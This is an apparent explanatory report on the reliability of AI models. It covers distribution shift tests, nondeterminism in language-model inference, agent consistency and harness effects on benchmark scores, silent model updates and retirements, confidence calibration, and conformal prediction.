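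They also recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a single measurement, such as file size. Let F_old(t) and F_new(t) be the shares of old and new files no larger than t. The test uses the largest gap between them:

D = max over t of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|.

With n files in each sample, a gap D above roughly 1.36 · √(2/n) would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For 1,000 files per sample, that limit is 0.061. If 50% of last year's files were under one megabyte but only 38% of this year's are, D is at least 0.12, so the test detects a shift.

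A detected shift may be harmless. With a million files per sample, the limit falls to 0.002, so the test will flag differences far too small to affect a detector. The test can also miss harmful changes. The standard version checks one measurement at a time, so it can miss a change in how two measurements combine. Because it doesn't use the right answers, it also cannot detect a pure concept shift like the one in the drone example. The segment tests do use the right answers, so the two methods complement each other.

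### New edge values in physical simulations

Some neural networks stand in for slow physical simulations. An engineer runs the simulation many times with different boundary conditions, such as the temperatures at the two ends of a metal bar. The engineer then trains a network on the results and uses it to get quick answers for new conditions.

The possible error is easiest to see where the right answer has a simple formula. A hot surface at absolute temperature T radiates heat in proportion to T⁴. Suppose a network has learned this relationship almost perfectly between 300 and 400 kelvin (27 to 127 °C). Many networks are built from linear pieces, so suppose that above 400 kelvin this one continues in a straight line with the slope it had there. At a temperature of 400 · (1 + s), the surface radiates (1 + s)⁴ times as much heat as at 400 kelvin, but the network predicts 1 + 4s times as much.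 Its prediction is 4% too low at 440 kelvin, 18% too low at 500 and 41% too low at 600.

A held-out test between 300 and 400 kelvin would reveal none of this. Because of underspecification, a second network with the same test score might predict a different curve above 400 kelvin.

Unlike someone who classifies documents, the engineer can easily compare new edge values with the training range. The check must also cover combinations of values. If the two ends of the bar never differed by more than 20 kelvin in training, a bar with one end at 300 kelvin and the other at 400 is a new case, even though each temperature is within the range.

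### When the old score predicts the new one

Sometimes a model's accuracy in old conditions is a good guide to its accuracy in new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They took new pictures from the same website and a similar period, and followed the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. The new scores closely followed a straight line:

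new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 70% on the old test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would get about 68.6%. Newer models gained slightly more on the new photographs than on the old ones. This is evidence that developers had not simply tuned their models to the old test set, which should have made the gains on the new photographs smaller.

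The drop was partly a side effect of how Recht and colleagues chose the new photographs. They matched the two sets on how often people agreed that a picture showed the object in its label. Because only a limited number of people judged each picture, some ambiguous pictures looked clearer than they were. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the agreement again and corrected for this bias. After the correction, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

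Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern under many other shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. In one test, 162 models classified satellite images. The original test images came from 2002 to 2013 and the new ones from 2016 to 2018, and the new score was the accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. After a standard rescaling of the accuracies, a straight line explained 98.4% of the variation in the new scores. Training a model on more data from the old conditions changed both its scores, but they still fell on the same line.

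They also give a simplified case in which such a line has to appear. Inputs from two classes form two round clouds of points in d dimensions. New conditions multiply the distance between the clouds by α, multiply their spread by γ, and push the clouds in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained only on the old data,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve, so that 95% becomes 1.64. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%, and one with 99% falls to 94.8%.

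The random push has little effect because most of its contributions to the score cancel out, as they did with the coin-toss changes to a linear model's inputs. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If an opponent who knows the models chooses the direction of the push, the contributions can add up and the line can disappear.

The line is more useful to an analyst for choosing a model than for judging how far to trust that model, because its slope and height differ from one shift to another. Estimating them takes labelled examples from the new conditions.

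### When it does not

Miller and colleagues found a clear exception in tissue slides from breast cancer patients. Models had to detect tumours in slides from a new hospital, whose staining and imaging differed from those in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from the new hospital. The spread persisted when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so the random seed cannot explain all of it. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

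Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets where the relationship reversed, and models with better scores in the old conditions did worse in the new ones. Shortcuts can cause this. In the earlier pneumonia example, a model that only identified the hospital was right 85% of the time. A model that examined the lungs and was right 80% of the time everywhere would score lower on the original test but higher at a third hospital. A developer who selected models by their original test scores would discard the better one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the relationship.

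Shortcuts also cause trouble for methods that try to predict accuracy in new conditions without labelled examples. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods ranked performance fairly well on groups within the data that lacked strong misleading correlations, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. They failed on groups with such correlations, where an analyst most needs a warning.

The ranking of recent satellite image models can also change from one country to another. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) compared four large pretrained image models as the basis for predicting commuter flows, scoring them from 0 to 1 on how much predicted and actual flows overlapped. RemoteCLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, led on 1,925 US counties with 0.602. When the researchers applied the system to 325 UK districts without retraining, AlphaEarth, whose training drew on geographical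 and physical data, led with 0.515. That was 33% higher than RemoteCLIP's score, which implies RemoteCLIP scored about 0.39. DINOv3 scored close to zero on a group of 14 cities around the world, despite its very large training set. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but an agency that relied on the US results to choose a model for the UK would have picked RemoteCLIP over the more accurate AlphaEarth.

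The evidence on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, is less detailed. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 of them on 9,295 Earth observation images and found continuing weaknesses in robustness, reasoning and the recognition of fine detail. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that most tests of such models use everyday photographs and generic questions, and that performance may fall sharply under unusual lighting or viewpoints. Few of these tests systematically vary the question's wording, so they offer little guidance to an analyst who changes both the satellite and the prompt.

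## Repeated runs, software settings and model versions

A language model can give a different answer even when the user hasn't changed the data or the prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice the text often differs between runs.

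### How rounding changes an answer

Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Storing 0.1 + 10²⁰ exactly takes 22 digits. The computer keeps about 16, so the 0.1 disappears before the subtraction. Language models often run on numbers with only two or three significant digits, because this is faster and saves memory.

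A model computes many long sums to produce each token. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the way the processor divides up the sums depends on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each of the processor's cores can add up a whole sum of 1,000 numbers. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software might give four cores 250 numbers each and then combine the results. The two methods can give slightly different totals, so the totals for the same prompt can change with the number of other people using the service.

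*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order of operations to the timing of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab argues that timing is not the cause in ordinary use of a language model, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on one processor gives exactly the same result every time.

A tiny difference in a total can change which token the model picks when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two texts therefore diverged at that word, and they can keep diverging because each later token depends on the text before it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for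 those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Long answers have more chances to split. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a text of n tokens stays the same with probability

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is 99% for 100 tokens but only 37% for 10,000. A one-word label should therefore be much steadier than the pages of reasoning that some models write before answering.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The runs produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time.

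All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. The experiment counted distinct texts rather than errors, so it does not show how often a rerun would change a fact or a label.

The researchers then made the calculation independent of batch size. Their software always splits a long sum into pieces of a fixed size, so 1,000 numbers become three pieces of 256 and one of 232 no matter how busy the server is. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical.

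The fix makes models run more slowly. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version still took about 60% longer than the standard software, though the researchers had not put much effort into making it faster. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version for SGLang, a program that many organisations use to run language models. Users of a commercial service can't install the fix themselves, and it doesn't guarantee the same answer on a different processor or software version.

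Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect accuracy. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the least stable model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduced these standard deviations to 0 and 0.12 points.

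They recommend 32-bit calculation for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise, they advise running the model several times with some randomness and reporting the average with error bars. Unlike a single run, repeated runs show an analyst which answers are unstable. The batch-size fix makes a near-tied answer repeatable but does not make it more likely to be right.

### Agents that repeat a task

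An agent's early steps determine what it sees later, so a small difference can lead to a different search, a different document and a different conclusion. Rabanser and colleagues tested how much this matters with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code.
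- τ-bench has an agent handle an airline customer's request by changing bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues scored the consistency of the outcomes using the success rate p on each task. The variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

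1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task scores 0.6², or 0.36, although two of its attempts disagree only 32% of the time. In general, the chance that two attempts disagree is half the difference between the score and 1. Estimating the success rate from five runs makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that passes a task half the time should score 0 on it, but scores estimated from five runs average 0.2.

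Three further tests changed the conditions:

- In the fault test, software made 20% of the agent's calls to tools go wrong, for example with a timeout or a server error.
- In the format test, it renamed fields and changed how data looked. A departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
- In the paraphrase test, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations such as "w/".

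Each of these scores is a ratio of accuracies with a maximum of 1, like the paraphrase measure described earlier. Most models scored near 1 for faults and format changes. Sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely across models. Most leading models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA, where a misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search. Rabanser and colleagues report that outcome consistency was low in all the models and that two years of new releases had improved overall reliability only slightly.

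"Low" is a fair description of some of these results but not all of them. The project's dashboard pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give these figures for two of the models:

| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 79.5 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Faults | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Format changes | 0.894 | 0.919 |
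| Paraphrases | 0.872 | 1.000 |

An agent would score 0.829, as GPT-5.5 did, if it had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks and the same result every time on the other 21. (The figures fit three runs per task better than the five in the paper.) The dashboard page *Agent* lists GPT-5.5's overall consistency as only 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench. This broader measure also reflects whether the agent took similar steps and used similar resources each time. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order.

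Rounding explains only part of this inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and kept their usual randomness. The GAIA agents also used the live web, where pages can change between runs, and the τ-bench agents talked to a simulated customer whose wording can vary. The combined effect is still what matters when deciding whether to rely on an agent, because real work includes all these sources of variation.

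The near-perfect fault scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In the published outline of the test software, a failed call gets up to three automatic retries, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The probability that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. If the software worked as outlined, an error reached the agent on only about 2% of calls, and an agent that made 20 calls had a 65% chance of never receiving one. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only some of the format changes that agents encounter in use.

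They tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its input. They note that other scaffolds could give quite different results.

### The software around the model

This software is also commonly called a "harness". In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported one model's scores on two harnesses on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on the other.

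The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Since the two best scores came from different reasoning settings, the rows of this table give a fairer comparison:

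| Reasoning setting | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The choice of harness changed results by more than 35 points at every setting. Reasoning had a large effect with the Standard harness and almost none with the other.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company kept the hidden reasoning and condensed the history. With the official harness, the model had to work out the game again after every move, and it also lost the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but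 ARC Prize's tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

Such a change is small for the developer, who turns on two settings, but it determines whether the model still has access to its earlier plans. It is more like letting a person keep their working between exam questions than changing the font of the paper. Brittlebench treats an edit as harmless only if it removes nothing the model needs. ARC Prize maintains that the Standard harness supplies everything necessary to solve each game, but that harness does not preserve the reasoning the model has already done. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is therefore poor evidence of brittleness in the strict sense, though it is good evidence that a score depends on the harness as well as the model.

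People easily overlook the harness when they compare models. OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9% score, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made the same comparison. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

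Harnesses also affect results on tasks closer to analysis. According to a December 2025 post in *Insights*, Claude Opus 4.5 with a new harness solved CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results. The same model had done much worse with the original harness, although some of the gain came from corrections to the grading. An agency that reads a vendor's test score therefore needs to know which harness produced it and whether its own staff will use the same one.

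### Updates behind an unchanged name

A supplier can replace a model, its safety rules or the software that runs it without changing the name that customers use to reach it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which performance on a test of whether numbers are prime differed by up to 60% between versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that, in the same comparison, repeating a question to the same version changed the answer only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, so noise between runs can't explain a change of that size. However, a change on one narrow test is little evidence of how the versions would label documents.

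*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes systematically. The researchers sent a tiny request to 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities of the first token. They detected 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Companies that host these models can change how they run them, although users might expect stability because the parameters are public. The method is very sensitive, so some of the changes may not have noticeably affected the answers users received.

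An analyst can run a simpler check by relabelling the same archived messages every month. Suppose a model normally gives a different label to 3% of 500 messages when nothing has changed. That is 15 messages, with a standard deviation of about four. If 40 labels change one month, the cause is probably not ordinary noise, and the analyst should not yet treat a shift in that month's new messages as a real trend.

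*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic tests that an update must pass before an organisation adopts it. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available during testing; otherwise, the tests can detect a change but not prevent it. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that after such a change, the model described in an organisation's compliance documents may no longer be the one it uses.

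### Retired models

Suppliers also withdraw old models. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published between 2022 and early 2026 for the language models they used. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's actual or planned retirement date fell before the paper's publication or within two years after it. In 256 mentions, the supplier had already retired the model by the day of publication. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a third came out after its retirement.

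These figures could rise, because Wolfrath and colleagues could count only retirements that suppliers had already announced. GPT-4 was the most common model in their data, appearing in about 2,500 papers. When they checked in July 2026, OpenAI planned to retire it on 23 October.

A finding can still be correct after the model that produced it is retired, and a finding that reappears with a different model is stronger than one that depends on the original. But if the new model gives a different result, a second team without access to the old one can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or the two models behave differently.

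Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the exact version of a model, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" rather than "GPT-4o". This helps readers identify what the researchers used, but it doesn't keep the model available. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no commercial supplier that let users choose an exact version, keep lasting access to it and be sure it would not change. They favour open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat, because a team can download, store and run these models itself. The team should also record its hardware and software, since a model with identical parameters can give different answers on a different processor.

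## Whether a model's confidence warns of failure

MYCIN could not handle cholera or the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, but it warned the user only about the bacterium. Failures without a warning do more damage, even when they are rarer, because an analyst can work around a failure they know about.

Suppose a tool labels 800 of 1,000 messages correctly and marks the other 200 as unreadable. The analyst reads and labels those 200, and all 1,000 labels are then correct. A second tool labels 900 correctly but doesn't indicate which 100 are wrong. The analyst has to read all 1,000 messages to find them, so the more accurate tool saves no work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts it as a success when a system abstains or passes a case to a person because its reasoning lacks support.

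A model's confidence could warn of failure. It can be measured as stated confidence, a figure such as "90%" that the model writes when asked how confident it is, or as token confidence, the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. To measure this, an evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

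ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and the other two terms are the average accuracy and average confidence in that bin. If a model states 90% confidence every time and is right 25% of the time, the two figures in the Air Force case, all its answers fall into one bin and the error is |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, which here compares right and wrong answers rather than patients with and without sepsis, as it did for the sepsis model. Researchers sometimes also call this property calibration, as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) points out, so a claim of "good calibration" needs checking against the formula used to measure it.

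A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help identify its mistakes. If a model is right 80% of the time and states 80% for every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the 200 wrong labels in 1,000 from the rest. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a case like this and got a calibration error of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also simulated an estimator that reported only how hard each question was. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, although it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

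A model can also be badly overconfident and still give useful warning of its errors. If its confidence is 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong, a user who knows this can catch every error by checking the answers below 97%.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

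### How well recent models do

Some recent models have good confidence estimates. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, two leading models had better Brier scores than the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and tended to be underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Scores were generally better with larger models and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in recent agents, but discrimination, the ability of confidence estimates to separate successes from failures, improved on only one of their two benchmarks.

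A model's stated confidence can also discriminate well between its right and wrong answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia questions. These figures are rough because there were 99 questions and each model made only eight or nine errors.

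A test closer to analytic work gave mixed results. In the company preprint *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave agents 41 questions of the kind a junior financial analyst might face, three times each. The agents searched either a folder of only relevant documents or a full folder that also contained irrelevant ones. The table covers the answers that two of the six models gave with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

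| Model | Folder | Answers at 90% or above | Mean confidence (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant documents | 97 of 123 | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full | 81 of 118 | 93.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant documents | 123 of 123 | 98.5 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full | 118 of 123 | 98.4 | 81.4 |

Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence whether it was right or wrong. The grading software made both models look somewhat more overconfident than they were, because it rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the full folder had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Provisional regrading lowered that to about 50%.

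Confidence can be much further off on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3%. Some of that gap arises because selecting problems with high estimates also selects overestimates. But an agent choosing which leads to pursue would make the same kind of selection.

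Small open-weight models are also overconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on a hard set of ten-option questions. The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

### Calibration when conditions change

According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration worsens under distribution shift even when a model keeps part of its accuracy. The paper also cites later work in which larger models and training datasets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data.

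Writing text in capital letters can worsen a model's calibration. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) put test messages into upper case, which should not change the right answer. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and its calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A version with further training was much better calibrated on the original messages, with an error of 0.056, but its error rose to 0.202 on the upper-case ones.

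The researchers then tried to correct the first model's confidence with a table that replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. A table built from ordinary text reduced the error on upper-case text from 0.260 to 0.169, and one built from upper-case text reduced it to 0.116. The first table therefore achieved about 63% of the second's reduction without needing labelled upper-case examples.

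Label shift breaks calibration without affecting discrimination. In the earlier hospital example, the share of alerts that were right fell from 27% to 9% when the illness became rarer, so an alarm that kept reporting 27% would be badly overconfident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the correction, which in terms of odds is

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

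The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). When the illness falls from 7% to 2% of patients, the alarm's old odds of 0.376 are multiplied by the ratio of the illness's new odds to its old odds. This gives 0.376 × (0.0204 / 0.0753) = 0.102, or a probability of 9%. The correction works only if the user knows the new base rate and if patients with and without the illness each look the same as before. If the illness becomes more common instead, the uncorrected alarm is underconfident.

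Another common correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's log odds by a constant chosen on labelled examples. Dividing by 2 turns 95% confidence into 81%. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that this only partly corrected overconfidence under distribution shift in language models trained on people's preferences between answers. The paper's own training method brought confidence close to accuracy.

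Other training methods have also helped, but only partly. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems and reduced their calibration error on new science and trivia questions, but it describes calibration on those questions as still challenging. For image classifiers, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower calibration error than most competing methods at every level of shift it tested.

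A method that is well calibrated on familiar data may not be reliable on other data. One such method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) did worse than uncorrected token probabilities on new kinds of mathematics.

### Whether confidence survives rewording

If two questions mean the same thing, a model should be equally confident in the same answer to both. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when confidence depends on the wording, it reflects something other than the state of the world.

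A model's stated confidence can change little when its instructions are reworded. Xia and colleagues reworded the instructions in ten ways for 11 models and compared the stated confidence across answers with the same meaning. On two sets of factual questions, the standard deviation of that confidence averaged only one or two percentage points.

This stability offers limited reassurance, because stated confidence also barely changed when a model gave an answer with a different meaning. Confidence that is always high will stay high under any paraphrase, even if it is poorly calibrated, and on one of the two sets the calibration error was 0.61. Xia and colleagues did not vary the questions, so their test does not cover an analyst who rewords one.

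The wording of the request for confidence matters more. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent ways, such as asking for the probability that the answer was wrong, and the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, a Mistral model given one paraphrased prompt almost never gave a readable confidence figure on three of the five datasets. On one of those datasets, only 0.2% of its replies included a readable figure.

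Token confidence depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured it for the same answers after two prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as the level of confidence.

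More elaborate measures may be steadier. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) estimated uncertainty from a model's output probabilities. The estimates were stable under paraphrase but changed materially when the same evidence appeared in a different order.

### Abstaining below a threshold

The simplest way to use confidence is to withhold the model's answers below a threshold and send those cases to a person. To choose the threshold, an analyst labels a sample of cases, sorts them by confidence, and finds the lowest threshold above which the error rate is acceptable. A lower threshold keeps more answers but usually lets through more errors.

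Sánchez's figures show how much this depends on discrimination. With only relevant documents, a 90% confidence threshold would withhold 21% of Fable 5's answers and cut its error rate from 10.6% to 5.2%. The same threshold would withhold none of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, so its error rate would stay at 17.1%.

An analyst who sets a confidence threshold assumes that answers above it will be as accurate in use as they were in the sample. This assumption fails if a change in conditions produces wrong answers with high confidence. Among Fable 5's answers with confidence above 90%, 5.2% were wrong (5 of 97) when it had only the relevant documents, and 11.1% were wrong (9 of 81) when it had the full folder. The increase could be due to chance, but an analyst relying on the 5.2% figure could not detect it from the confidence alone.

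A confidence threshold's main weakness is confident errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found near-zero confidence on questions that a model declined to attempt, but high confidence on questions it got wrong. A threshold would therefore mostly catch the declined questions, where the lack of an answer already shows the problem.

The threshold can also be brittle. In Meyer and colleagues' tests, between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% cut-off only because the researchers asked for the confidence differently. Asking the question several times and trusting only unanimous answers did not solve the problem, because three further samples all repeated the original mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

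### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model's confidence does not reliably fall when an input is unlike its training data. A simple classifier with two labels computes a score s and turns it into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 88% for a score of 2 and 98% for a score of 4. An input unlike anything in training can score 10 and get a confidence of 99.995%, because the score depends on distance from the boundary between the labels, and unfamiliar inputs can lie far from it.

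A separate detector can instead measure how far an input lies from the training data. The analyst uses familiar inputs to set its threshold, for example so that it flags 5% of them. At that setting, if 100 of 10,000 documents are unfamiliar and the detector catches 80, it will also flag 495 familiar ones, so only 14% of its flags will be right. That may still be worthwhile, since people would check 575 documents instead of 10,000.

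Other detectors look for a change in a stream of inputs. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) tracks the entropy of a model's output,

H = −Σ p · log p,

which is low when one token takes nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A procedure called the Page-Hinkley test adds up how far H exceeds its usual level, less a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total has climbed far enough. Suppose the usual level is 0.5, the allowance 0.1 and the limit 2. If new documents raise H to 0.9, each adds 0.3 and the alarm goes off at the seventh.

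After an alarm, the system compares the model's stated confidence with the probability that the model judges the answer true, then adjusts some of the model's parameters to reduce the difference. The adjustment needs no labelled examples, but afterwards the model in use is no longer exactly the one the analyst tested.

All these detectors work only if the features they measure change when the model's accuracy does. The earlier radar study found such a link in only one of its four sets of images. A model that relies on a shortcut could remain just as confident in a new hospital, so its entropy would not change. A detector that examines only inputs also cannot find a pure concept shift like the one in the drone example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* lists which signals to use beyond low confidence as an open question.

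### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For a 90% guarantee with 99 labelled examples, the standard procedure is as follows:

1. For each example, compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold, q.
3. For a new case, include every answer whose own score is at most q.

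If q is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose a model's probabilities for a message are 0.55 for "attack", 0.25 for "accident", 0.15 for "theft" and 0.05 for "other". The set then contains "attack" and "accident".

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old scores and the new one is equally likely. The new case's score, computed for its right answer, is then equally likely to land in each of the 100 positions. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. For n examples and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model will produce large sets.

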